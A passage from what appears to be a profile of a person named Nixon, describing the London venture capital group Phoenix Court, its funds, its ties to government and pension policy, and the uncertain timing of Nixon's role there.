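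Phoenix Court, the venture capital group where Nixon became chief of staff, has a direct interest in the same question. It raises money from large investors and buys stakes in young companies. In June 2022, it announced $500 million in new money and described its four funds. LocalGlobe backs companies at the very beginning, Latitude those starting to grow quickly, and Solar larger ones on their way to the stock market. Basecamp supports more than 50 new funds and individual investors around the world. The group also gives a share of its profits to a foundation that supports organisations near its London office.

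Saul Klein, its co-founder, said then that less than 20% of the money invested in the region's larger start-ups came from domestic investors. Foreign pension funds therefore get much of the benefit when such a company succeeds. Business Quarter's *Phoenix Court secures fresh institutional backing* (2026) reported a similar complaint four years later. Phoenix Court found that, of about 1,800 UK venture-backed companies with annual revenue above £20 million, fewer than 1% had money from the big asset managers linked to the Mansion House initiative, a government-backed effort to get pension money into private companies. The group may be right, but it would also gain if British institutions invested more in venture capital.

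The group has close links with government. The state-owned British Business Bank committed £50 million to it in September 2026, as part of a relationship with the group's funds worth several hundred million pounds. DSIT appointed Klein to its first board, so Klein was helping to guide the department while Nixon and colleagues wrote about how to reform it. Ninjeri Pandit, who leads the group's special projects, spent four years in No. 10 and ran its Policy Unit, according to Phoenix Court's *Ninjeri Pandit*. Pandit and Nixon must have overlapped there in 2021 or 2022, but it is unclear whether they worked together.

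Phoenix Court does not say when Nixon joined or what their duties are. They probably moved there between October 2024, the date of their last known newsletter post for Onward, and September 2025. On 18 September 2025, Nixon hosted a private day for senior executives from large investors, which Phoenix Court (2025) advertised as a look at its strategy, team and plans. According to the event page, 22 people attended. Nixon's work there therefore included dealing with investors whose money the group wants, as well as with government.

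That event is Nixon's latest dated appearance at Phoenix Court, and it is unclear whether they were still there in late 2026. BeaconStoneVC's *Firm Snapshot* (2026), a directory entry updated in April 2026, does not list Nixon, but it names only 27 of the group's 37 staff, so this is poor evidence that Nixon had left.
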